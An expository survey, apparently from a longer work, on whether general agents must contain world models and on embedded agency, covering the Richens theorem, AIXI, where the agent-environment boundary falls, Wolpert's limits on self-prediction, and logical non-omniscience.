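The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The transition probabilities never change, there are at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal instead of a reward. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in it, now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine simple ones in sequences and offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number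 of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent is a deterministic policy that takes the history and the goal and returns an action. It has failure rate $\delta$ if its probability of success at every goal up to depth $n$ is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. If the best possible agent would succeed at a goal 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ has to succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues make no other assumption about how the agent works or was trained.

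To see how an agent's choices reveal a probability, suppose that an investigator wants to know the probability $p$ that the short corridor is clear. The robot is at its charging station. The investigator gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- drive forwards first, then try the short corridor 25 times and find it clear at most $k$ times;
- turn on the spot first, then try the short corridor 25 times and find it clear more than $k$ times.

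The first action has no effect on the corridor, but it commits the robot to one of the alternatives. A good agent will pick the likelier one. If $p = 0.8$ and $k = 19$, the probability of at most 19 clear trips is 38%, so the robot should turn on the spot. If $k = 20$, the probability of at most 20 is 58%, so it should drive forwards. The investigator asks about each value of $k$, finds that the robot's choice switches at 20, and divides 20 by 25 to estimate $p$ as 0.8. The investigator needs only the robot's first action, so the robot never has to make the 25 trips.

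An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.1, the alternative it picks must be at least 0.9 times as likely as the other, so in this example it must still switch at 20. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 19, 20 or 21, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84.

Each trip counts as two sub-goals, one for reaching the junction and entering the corridor and one for the result. With the opening action, 25 trips make a goal of depth 51. Richens and colleagues prove that for any depth $n$ above 1, the estimate $\hat{P}$ of a transition probability $P$ satisfies

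$$\big|\hat{P} - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{50 \times 0.9}} \approx 0.105$$

at depth 51, and about 0.053 at depth 201. Making the goals four times as long halves the largest possible error. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must contain an accurate model if it can maintain that rate on long enough goals. It reaches the same bound of 0.105 at depth 451.

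The agent can remain ignorant of rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the bound on the error in the agent's estimate at depth 51 and failure rate 0.1 is about 0.021, twice the probability. An agent that treats the event as impossible can therefore stay within the theorem's bound.

The result differs from older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, that show how to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices. The inferred beliefs and preferences would make the choices rational, but the beliefs may have nothing to do with the actual environment. One might be able to fit them even to an agent that acts at random. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent actually succeeds, which ties the recovered model to the real transition probabilities.

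### One-step goals and an experiment

Agents that pursue only immediate goals, which Richens and colleagues call myopic, don't need a world model. To have the best chance of reaching the delivery point in one step, the robot has to know which action is most likely to get it there, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that it may be impossible to infer any transition probability from a myopic agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. In their proof, all the actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

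Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. They then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

| Goal depth | Average error after 500 training steps | Average error after 10,000 training steps |
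|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

More training reduced the error considerably, but increasing the goal depth beyond about 50 reduced it little further. The remaining error was probably in what the agents had learned. With 100 combinations of state and action, 500 random steps provide only about five examples of each on average, while 10,000 steps provide about a hundred.

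All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities, because the agents did well on average. This suggests that it could work on agents that don't meet the theorem's conditions. But the agents were all model-based, although the method had no access to their models. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but provides no evidence that model-free agents have one.

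### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original proof requires a deterministic agent that sees the whole state of its environment. The warehouse robot's camera shows only one aisle, and many learned policies choose actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements.

For randomised agents, the investigator looks at how often the agent picks each alternative instead of which one it picks. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent could achieve a rate of one half by tossing a fair coin, which would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. With $p = 0.5$ and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 for 25 trials and 0.08 for 100, compared with 0.105 and 0.053 for deterministic agents.

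The same bound holds when the agent can't see the full state, even if every state looks identical to it. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so the agent can pursue them as well as possible without knowing where it is. After its first action, a robot with tape over its camera could wander at random until it had entered the short corridor 25 times, and no other strategy would give it a better chance of success. The robot needs knowledge only for its first decision, when it must know how often the corridor is clear.

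Cifuentes therefore adds two cautions. First, the goals refer to the true states of the environment, so the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. Second, a penalty for taking too long could make the result false, since random wandering would no longer be the best strategy.

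A goal about 25 trips has to list every possible order of clear and blocked trips, about 33.5 million sequences, but Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences each are enough. For example, the investigator could ask the robot to choose between finding the corridor clear seven times in a row and finding it blocked once. If $p = 0.8$, seven clear trips have a probability of $0.8^7 \approx 0.21$ and one blocked trip has a probability of 0.2, so an optimal robot chooses the clear trips. With eight clear trips, the probability falls to about 0.17 and the robot chooses the blocked trip. From these two choices, the investigator can infer that $p$ is between about 0.797 and 0.812. An agent can therefore reveal an accurate model even if it is competent at a much smaller range of goals.

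### How far this answers Brooks

Brooks's robot gets its information by looking at the world when it needs to. The robot in the proof has to commit itself before it has tried the corridor, and no single camera image shows how often a corridor is clear, so it must already have that information. This gives Richens and colleagues a strong answer to Brooks for agents that can take on a wide range of long goals without practice. Such agents must have learned how their environment behaves, whether or not anyone built a model into them. Richens and colleagues also cite studies that found signs of implicit world models, and even planning, inside networks trained with model-free methods.

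The theorem is a weaker answer to Brooks's claim about explicit representations. The recovered probabilities are a function of the agent's policy, and Richens and colleagues state that they haven't shown the agent uses them to plan. No part of the agent has to resemble the transition table that the investigator writes down. The theorem also doesn't apply to a robot with one fixed job, or to one that is allowed to try the corridor a few times before committing, and Brooks's method might work very well for such robots.

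Richens and colleagues study a finite environment with the agent outside it, so the theorem also doesn't show that an embedded agent can model its whole world. The recovered model covers the environment's transitions but not the hardware that computes the policy, and they set no limit on the size of that hardware. A box that destroys the robot's processor would also violate the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other.

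For an agent with limited memory, the theorem is more useful in reverse. If an agent is too small to hold estimates of the transition probabilities within the theorem's bound for a given depth and failure rate, it can't achieve that failure rate on every goal of that depth. Even the small environment in the experiment has 2,000 of these probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state.

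## What it means to be outside the environment and larger than it

Demski and Garrabrant explain the difference between dualistic and embedded agents with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns a sequence of button presses into a sequence of pixels. He is also clever enough to hold the whole game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any game he knows what every sequence of presses would produce. He never has to think about his own brain, because the game doesn't contain it.

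Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no function to feed her actions into. Her choice is one more fact about the world, and since she will take only one action, it is hard to explain what makes it better than actions that never happen. She is smaller than her world and consists of the same kinds of parts as everything around her, so she can change herself, and other things can change her.

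The Go program is much like Alexei, and the warehouse robot is much like Emmy. But the two characters differ in several ways, and a real agent can resemble Alexei in some and Emmy in others.

### What "outside" involves

An agent can be outside its environment in at least four senses:

- fixed channels: the agent and the environment affect each other only through actions and percepts;
- a protected policy: nothing in the environment can overwrite the rule by which the agent chooses;
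- free actions: the agent's model accepts any action as an input and does not predict which one the agent will take;
- no copies: the environment contains no copy of the agent and nothing else that can predict it.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call a model dualistic if actions are the agent's only means of affecting the environment and the environment's only source of information about the agent. This definition covers both the channels between agent and environment and copies of the agent within the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, instead emphasise that the policy is protected, meaning the environment cannot alter it. A protected policy can still respond to percepts. If the robot turns left because its camera shows a blocked corridor,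 its policy is working normally. If a leaking pipe corrupts its memory and it turns left at every junction from then on, the environment has overwritten the policy.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) represents an environment as $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$, the probability of the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The actions are free in the sense that $\nu$ gives a probability for the percepts under every possible sequence of actions, but no probability for the actions themselves. A percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones.

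An agent can have some of these properties without the others. Hutter's pair of Turing machines has fixed channels and a protected policy, but the environment can still contain a copy of the agent's program. For example, suppose two warehouse robots with the same program arrive at opposite ends of a narrow aisle, and each can enter or wait. If their situations look identical to them, they will both enter or both wait. A robot that treats its own action as free and the other robot's as fixed will also consider entering while the other waits, which can't happen.

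*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can also have fixed channels while it is physically part of its environment. One of its example environments is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. A finite patch of cells can work as a computer, and therefore as an agent. At each step, the rest of the grid can affect the patch only through the ring of cells around it. If the cells that can affect the agent's internal state are exactly its inputs, the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory acting on a partially observable MDP.

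But nothing protects such an agent. A stray pattern could drift across the ring and scramble the cells that hold the agent's memory. In the mathematics, this would count as an observation followed by a change of internal state.

### What "larger" involves

According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that is larger than its environment can hold an exact model of it and think through the consequences of every possible action. If the agent is unsure which environment it is in, it can hold a model of every possible one. Holding the models requires storage, and working out the consequences requires computing power.

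A Go program can easily store the board, since a position takes less than 600 bits. But there are about 16.7 billion ways to play just the first four moves. Leike and Hutter point out that Go would be trivial with infinite computing power, because a program could expand the entire tree of possible games. Real programs can examine only a tiny part of it. Similarly, Sutton and Barto observe that a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

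An agent can run out of storage for the alternatives even when each one is small. Suppose each of the warehouse's 40 aisles is either quiet or busy. One complete description takes 40 bits, but there are $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, possible descriptions. To store an eight-byte probability for each one, the robot would need nearly nine terabytes. It could assume that the aisles are independent and store only 40 probabilities, but then it could never learn, for example, that a delivery from one supplier makes several aisles busy at once.

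An agent can lack all of these resources and still be outside its environment, like the thermostat whose environment is a simulated city. If Alexei switches to an online game with a million other players, he still sees only the screen and touches only the controller, but he can no longer model the whole game in his head.

Researchers in continual learning, who study agents that never stop learning, often assume a situation like this. Lewandowski and colleagues credit Javed and Sutton (2024) with the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is bigger than the agent. Experimenters often build this into their tests by keeping the agent separate from the environment but limiting how much it can store or how complicated a function its neural network can represent. Such an agent may be too small to learn the best fixed policy, so it has to keep adapting. A robot that can remember only ten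 of the 40 aisles could keep replacing old aisles with the ones where it is working. In traditional reinforcement learning, the environment usually has a limited capacity while designers can keep enlarging the agent, so in principle the agent can always become larger than the environment.

### AIXI as the exact case

AIXI has no limit on its storage or computing power. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing an action in one line, with $a$ for actions instead of his earlier $y$:

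$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1 \ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each $q$ is a program that could be the environment, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine that runs it. The last sum includes only the programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. This sequence contains everything AIXI has perceived so far, followed by one possible future up to the end of its lifetime in cycle $m$. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The total weight of these programs measures how likely that future is.

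The square brackets contain the total reward in that future. Each sum over $o$ and $r$ averages over the percepts that might come next, and each $\max$ picks the best action in the situation AIXI would then be in. The sums and maxima alternate because AIXI will choose each later action after seeing the percepts before it. The $\arg\max$ on the left returns the present action with the highest total.

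Suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and only two programs fit its history. Program A is 10 bits long and program B is 12 bits long, so A has four times the weight of B, and their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. (The formula doesn't convert weights into probabilities, since dividing every total by the same number doesn't change which is largest.) Going left earns 1 if the environment is A and nothing if it is B. Going right earns nothing if the environment is A and 3 if it is B. The expected reward is $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ for going left and $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ for going right, so AIXI goes left.

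A program drops out of the sum for good when its output differs from what AIXI perceives. Hutter doesn't need to add random environments separately, because he can represent them as mixtures of deterministic ones.

The weights come from the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as the output of a universal Turing machine whose input is a series of coin flips. The probability that the flips spell out a particular 10-bit program is $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024. The prior probability that the output begins with a string $x$ is the sum over all programs $p$ whose output begins that way:

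$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

A short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, so this string has a fairly high prior probability. A string of a million digits without any pattern has a very low prior probability, because a program that prints it must be about as long as the string. In AIXI's version of the prior, the programs also take the agent's actions as input.

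Every environment in AIXI's sum is computable, meaning that a program can work out what the environment will do, but AIXI itself is not computable. Adding up the weights requires identifying which programs output a particular sequence, and no general method can distinguish a program that will eventually output the next symbol from one that will run for ever without doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*, no Turing machine can, in general, compute AIXI's best action.

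Hutter still described AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, although nobody could tell when it had. Leike and Hutter later proved that AIXI isn't limit-computable under its standard definition with an endless future and discounted rewards. One obstacle is that a program can keep improving its estimates of two actions' values without ever determining whether they are equal. This doesn't matter if the agent can take any action whose value is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the best, and Leike and Hutter showed that such a version of AIXI is limit-computable under a slightly different definition of value.

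AIXI is larger than its environments in a stronger sense than having more memory. It considers only computable environments, so when no program can reproduce all its choices, none of these environments can contain an exact copy of it or of a second AIXI. A computable environment can contain an exact copy of a computable agent. The same is true of AIXI if it has a fixed, finite lifetime, because its choices then fit into a finite table, and some program contains that table even if nobody can find it.

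Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXI*tl*, but it still needs far more computation than the agents it is meant to outperform. Those are all the agents whose programs are at most $l$ bits long and run for at most $t$ steps. AIXI*tl* needs on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, which for $l = 100$ is about $10^{30}$ times the limit for those agents.

### Why researchers make these assumptions

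Free actions turn a choice into the maximisation of a function. If each action $a$ comes with a probability distribution $P_a$ over percepts, and $u(e)$ is the value of percept $e$, the agent should choose

$$\arg\max_{a} \sum_{e} P_a(e)\,u(e)$$

Everitt and colleagues call this Savage decision theory and say it is straightforward when the environment is known. If the agent is part of the environment, it is less clear what $P_a$ should be, because an action can also be evidence about the environment. In their example, looking at cat pictures online is a way to procrastinate, but may also be a sign that the air in the room is bad.

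With enough computing power, the agent can do the maximisation exactly. An agent with two actions and a lifetime of 20 cycles in a known deterministic environment has only $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible sequences of actions, and it can try them all in its model. Hutter admits that finding the best policy is this easy only because he assumes, unrealistically, that the agent knows its environment completely.

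An agent with room to represent every possible environment has guarantees about its learning. If a Bayesian agent gives the true environment some prior probability, its predictions converge to the true probabilities. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this holds even when the future differs from the past, and without the Markov property. The guarantee covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes, so a robot that has given up on the short corridor may remain wrong about it.

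Learning is also fast with the Solomonoff prior. Leike and Hutter cite a bound for data from any computable source. If a predictor that knew the source would make $E$ errors, a predictor that starts from the Solomonoff prior makes at most $E + O(\sqrt{E})$. For example, if the informed predictor made 10,000 errors, the other would make at most roughly a constant times 100 more. Leike and Hutter consider it a rather weak assumption that the true environment is among AIXI's hypotheses, because AIXI has so many. An agent without room for so many hypotheses can't rely on that assumption.

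In games, the assumptions about the channels are often true. Everitt and colleagues write that dualism is accurate for programs that play chess, Go or video games, and that this explains why it is so common in AI research. The experimenter writes the code that carries moves to the game and observations back to the program, and can pause the game while the program computes its next move. Hutter reports that a practical approximation of AIXI learned Pac-Man, noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The ghosts in Pac-Man could not damage the program playing it.

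Even a game may not satisfy all the assumptions. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, so its environment contained a copy of it. This did little harm because the players take turns, so the opponent's last move is always on the board before the program moves.

Researchers also have a dualistic view of the agents they design. They can try different agents in the same decision problem and keep the one that does best. Demski and Garrabrant object that anyone who does this has already divided the world into an agent and an environment with a hole for the agent, "which is most of the work". An embedded agent has to choose without anyone having made that division for it.

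### A boundary set by control

Sutton and Barto put the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's control, which assumes much less than Hutter does about AIXI. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they count even a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs as part of the environment. They also place the calculation of the reward in the environment, even if it happens inside the agent's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to set it at will.

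One can also draw the boundary between agent and environment in different places. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the steering wheel and pedals, the torque on the tyres, or decisions about where to go. In practice, the choice of states, actions and rewards determines where the boundary is. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that moving the boundary can change the value functions even when the problem stays the same, and that the same analysis may give different performance guarantees. For example, if a robot compresses its camera images before using them, the compression can count as part of the agent or part of the environment.

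Sutton and Barto's rule still allows for fixed channels, because the modeller creates them by deciding which signals count as actions, states and rewards. It also allows for free actions, because the agent's choice is the only thing it controls absolutely. But the rule does not support a protected policy, because it covers only the agent's control over things, not their effects on the agent. If the robot can rewrite its memory at will, the memory is inside the boundary, but a falling box can still destroy it.

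Sutton and Barto's example of a recycling robot, which collects empty drink cans, shows how a model can hide this problem. The robot's battery has two levels, high and low. If the robot searches for cans when the battery is low, it may run out of power. In the model, this is an ordinary transition in which the robot gets a reward of −3, someone rescues it, and the next state is "high". The policy then continues as before, even though the robot shut down.

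The rule doesn't exclude copies either. A second robot with the same program is a part of the environment that the first robot can't change at will. The agent also doesn't have to be larger than its environment, because the boundary doesn't depend on what the agent knows or can compute. For example, a robot that remembers only ten aisles has as clear a boundary as AIXI does.

Sutton and Barto allow actions that are entirely mental, such as choosing what to think about. The warehouse robot could have one action for planning for one second and another for planning for ten seconds, with its battery charge as part of the state. It could then learn when planning longer is worth the power. But deciding how long to plan also takes time and power, and the model includes them only if the designer adds them.

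## Why a complete world model does not fit inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an embedded agent can store an exact model of its world. *Embedded World-Models*, part of the web edition of their work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the reason in one line: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Taken literally, the line is false, because a program can contain a complete description of itself. But there is a good argument about size behind it, and a separate argument that has nothing to do with size.

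### Counting states

The argument from size has three premises:

1. An exact model of the world has a different memory state for each state the world could be in.
2. The agent's memory is part of the world, so a complete model has to cover the memory too.
3. A part of the world has fewer possible states than the whole.

It follows that some memory states must stand for more than one world state, so the model is not exact.

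Suppose the whole warehouse, including the robot, consists of 20 switches, and 8 of them are the robot's memory. The warehouse has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible states and the memory has $2^8 = 256$, so each memory state must stand for 4,096 warehouse states on average.

If the memory were outside the warehouse, 20 memory switches would be enough. Inside the warehouse, a ninth memory switch doubles the number of memory states, but it also doubles the number of warehouse states. With $m$ bits of memory and $r$ bits of everything else, the ratio is

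$$\frac{2^{m+r}}{2^m} = 2^r$$

However much memory the robot adds, the ratio stays the same. It falls to 1 only if the world contains nothing except the memory.

This calculation assumes that every combination of memory and surroundings can occur. If the memory and the rest of the warehouse each have 12 switches, and some mechanism keeps each memory switch in the same position as its partner outside, only 4,096 warehouse states can occur. Each then has its own memory state, even though the memory is only half of the warehouse. This doesn't help a real robot, whose memory can hold only a small fraction of the detail in its surroundings and is partly needed for planning.

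A more serious objection is that an agent lives in only one world. It needs a separate memory state for every possible world state only if it has to be ready for all of them. A description of the actual world might be short. In the Game of Life, for example, the rule takes a sentence or two to state, and one starting pattern of five black cells changes for 1,103 steps before it settles down. The rule and those five cells determine everything that happens on the grid. MIRI accepts that an agent smaller than its world could know the true physics and the starting conditions.

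Such an agent would be lucky, because there are only 256 descriptions of 8 bits, enough for at most one in 4,096 of the warehouse's states. Short laws of physics don't guarantee that the starting state has a short description.

The premise that a part is smaller than the whole can also fail for descriptions. A short program can print every million-digit number in order, but a program that prints only one of them usually has to be almost as long as the number. Similarly, a few laws might describe a whole universe, while a description of one robot in it, including everything in its memory, could be much longer.

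### A program that contains its own source code

Including the memory in the model seems to lead to an infinite regress. A complete floor plan on the warehouse wall would have to show the wall with the floor plan on it, which would have to show a smaller floor plan, and so on until the ink ran out. Programs can avoid this regress. The following instruction shows how:

> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

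Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the instruction itself. The phrase appears once as a command and once as the text that the command applies to, so a third copy isn't needed. A quine, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, is a program that prints its own source code in this way.

The recursion theorem, proved by the logician Stephen Kleene, makes the trick general. Let $f(p, x)$ be any computation on the source code $p$ of a program and an input $x$. There is always a program $q$ such that

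$$q(x) = f(q, x)$$

Quining lets a programmer include the step "get my own source code" in any program. Demski and Garrabrant use it to write an agent program and a universe program that refer to each other. The agent chooses 5 or 10 dollars, and the universe program returns the amount chosen. Such an agent can have an exact model of a world that contains it.

Source code stays the same while a program runs, but the program's memory changes at every step. To predict what its memory will contain, the program could run a copy of itself. But if the copy uses the same method, it will run another copy, and none of them will ever finish.

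### A description without its consequences

Suppose the robot has an exact description of the warehouse's present state and the laws that govern it, and has to predict from these whether the short corridor will be clear in ten seconds. If it simulates everything in the warehouse, it has to simulate its own processor as well. Without a shortcut, the processor needs at least ten seconds to reproduce ten seconds of its own work, and it also has to simulate the forklifts, so the prediction arrives too late to be useful.

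The robot can often make a prediction without simulating every step. If a machine repeats the same two movements forever, for example, the robot can work out directly what the machine will be doing after a million steps. But no shortcut works for everything. If the warehouse contains a general-purpose computer with unlimited storage, a complete prediction would have to include whether each program on it will ever stop, and no program can determine that in every case. Even with a finite computer, running the program may be the quickest way to find its result.

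A small agent may be able to store the right description of its world, but it can't in general compute all the consequences in time to act on them. This part of the argument from size holds despite the objections. MIRI contrasts such an agent with the usual Bayesian agent, which knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The other argument would apply even to an agent with unlimited memory and speed. In MIRI's example, someone wants to draw an accurate map of a road that is still under construction, but the construction crew will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. If the map shows the road to the east of a hill, the crew builds it to the west, and if the map shows it to the west, the crew builds it to the east. No map the mapmaker draws can be accurate, even though it has to get only one bit right.

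Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, set out the structure of such cases. A predictor must write down a prediction $P$, either 0 or 1, at a fixed time. Another system later takes an action $A$, also 0 or 1. The prediction is correct if $P = A$. If the other system learns the prediction and always does the opposite, then $A = \text{not-}P$, and the predictor has to satisfy

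$$P = \text{not-}P$$

which has no solution.

This can happen even if the laws of nature determine every event. Suppose the mapmaker, finding no solution, draws the road to the east by default. Everyone, including the mapmaker, can then work out that the crew will build it to the west. But if the mapmaker drew it to the west, the crew would build it to the east.

An observer outside the universe doesn't have this problem, because the crew can't react to a prediction made out there. Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. The laws and the starting state already determine both $P$ and $A$, and requiring the prediction to be correct adds a third equation. For an outside observer, that equation determines a third unknown, the observer's own prediction, but for a predictor inside the universe there is no third unknown, and three equations in two unknowns may have no solution.

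Keeping a prediction secret stops a person from deliberately defying it, unless they can work it out for themselves. In a version by the philosopher Michael Scriven, the person has the same information and abilities as the predictor, and so can defy the prediction without being told it. Other philosophers objected that the outcome depends on which side calculates faster. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a real prediction must be finished some time before the action, which leaves the person time to respond.

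A system can defeat a predictor without having free will, or even a mind. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács describes a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb. An all-knowing computer has to press a red or blue button at 11:59 to predict which bulb will light at noon, and a simple circuit then lights the other one. Takács concludes that "scientific determinism", defined as the possibility of predicting every event, is false. The laws of nature could still determine what the box does, even if no computer in the same universe could predict it correctly.

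A prediction can affect its subject and still come true. When an action depends on the prediction, the predictor has to solve $P = f(P)$, where $f(P)$ is the action that follows prediction $P$. If the crew always followed the map, every map would be correct. Rummens and Cuypers consider solvable cases like this exceptional, which is too pessimistic for predictions of quantities. Suppose the robot posts a forecast of the share $q$ of forklift drivers who will use a certain aisle. The drivers avoid crowds, so the actual share is $0.8 - 0.6q$. A forecast of 80% would lead to a share of only 32%, but a forecast of 50% would come true. At least one forecast will come true whenever $f$ is continuous and maps every share between 0 and 1 to a share between 0 and 1. The road crew's case has no such solution because a map must show the road on one side or the other.

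When a prediction has no noticeable effect on its subject, the problem disappears. Rummens and Cuypers point out that astronomers can ignore the gravitational effect of their calculations on Jupiter. To remove such effects completely, a predictor would need what Karl Popper called a "one-way membrane", through which it could learn about its subject without affecting it. Hutter's private work tape similarly protects his agent, because the environment can't read the agent's predictions.

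### Popper, MacKay and Wolpert

In 1950, Popper argued that a physical machine can't fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers find three arguments in his work, two of which resemble the argument from size. One is that a machine can't describe its own act of describing, and the other is that it can't contain enough information about itself.

Popper's remaining argument relies on Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal theory rich enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose a machine will later be asked whether all the information it then has is consistent. Popper argues that because the machine can't settle this question, it can't predict now whether it will be able to answer. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a machine that responds to all mathematical questions with an error message, and its behaviour would be easy to predict. The argument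 therefore shows at most that a machine that tries to answer such questions can't predict all its answers. It doesn't show that no machine can predict its own behaviour, or establish Popper's conclusion that classical physics leaves the future open.

Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that a person's choice is undetermined until they make it, in the sense that no prediction of the choice has an unconditional claim on their belief. Suppose a scientist scans Anna's brain and correctly predicts that she will take the stairs. If Anna hears the prediction and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state that the scientist scanned, so the prediction may now be wrong. The scientist might find another prediction that would come true if she believed it, but it might not come true if she didn't.

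This shows that a prediction can depend on whether the person believes it, but the scientist may still be able to predict Anna's choice in secret. Rummens and Cuypers find MacKay's notion of truth implausible because it requires a prediction to be true whatever Anna hears or believes, even though both help cause her choice. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) also rejects MacKay's claim that a prediction can't account for the effect of the person learning it. He points out that the Bellman equation and adaptive control theory deal with such effects. The forecast for the aisle also accounts for them.

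Wolpert's own result is more general and has an exact proof. He considers the set $U$ of all possible histories of the universe. An "inference device" consists of two functions on this set. $X(u)$ is how someone sets up the device in history $u$, including the question it has to answer, and $Y(u)$ is its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no. Let $\Gamma(u)$ be some fact about the history, such as the number of forklifts in an aisle at noon. The device infers $\Gamma$ if, for each possible value $\gamma$, there is a setup $x$ such that in every history with $X(u) = x$,

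$$Y(u) = 1 \text{ exactly when } \Gamma(u) = \gamma$$

No device can infer every yes-or-no fact, because none can infer its own answer. If someone asks a device, "Will your answer be no?", both yes and no are wrong, because a correct answer would require $Y(u) = -Y(u)$.

The question doesn't have to mention the device. Each state of the universe in which the device's screen shows "yes" at 11:59 leads to some state at noon. These noon states form a set, and the device is asked whether the universe at noon will be in a state outside it. If the screen shows "yes" at 11:59, the universe will be in the set, so the answer is wrong. If it shows "no", the universe will be outside the set (provided the laws of physics never turn two different states into the same one), so the answer is wrong again. The same is true even if the device's program contains the correct answer, or if the device answers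 after the event.

Wolpert also proves that two devices can't infer each other if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Suppose robots A and B could infer each other. A would have a setup that guarantees the same answer as B, and B would have a setup that guarantees the opposite answer to A. If the robots used these setups at the same time, their answers would have to be both the same and different.

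None of this depends on chaos, quantum mechanics or limited computing power. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) makes the same point about its limits on inference devices, which it derives from the definition of a device alone. Those limits would hold even if agents could outperform Turing machines or send signals faster than light. The paper applies its framework to control and memory as well as observation and prediction.

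Most facts could still be predictable under these theorems. Wolpert proves that for any single fact $\Gamma$, some device could infer it. The warehouse robot might predict every forklift correctly and fail only on questions that depend on its own answers. Ismael notes in *The Open Universe* that physicists rarely face self-reference because they usually model other systems, but that any description of the whole universe must involve it.

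### Probabilities for unproved statements

An agent that can't work out everything that follows from its beliefs needs a way to reason about what it hasn't worked out yet, and ordinary probability theory doesn't provide one. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) use the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from $1 + 1 = 2$, and the laws of probability don't allow a statement to be less probable than one that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of the digit as of $1 + 1 = 2$, without doing any calculation.

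According to MIRI, if an agent starts with imperfect probabilities and applies Bayes' rule whenever it finds a proof, its beliefs can swing wildly instead of settling down. No computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough theory, so none of the agent's hypotheses is entirely correct. Bayes' rule also requires each hypothesis to give a definite probability to each observation. If the agent hasn't worked out what a hypothesis predicts, it doesn't know how much credit to give the hypothesis for an observation.

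Garrabrant and colleagues propose a different standard, based on betting. A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a series of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who has calculated a digit of $\pi$ can always beat someone who hasn't. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require protection only against bettors with limited computing time.

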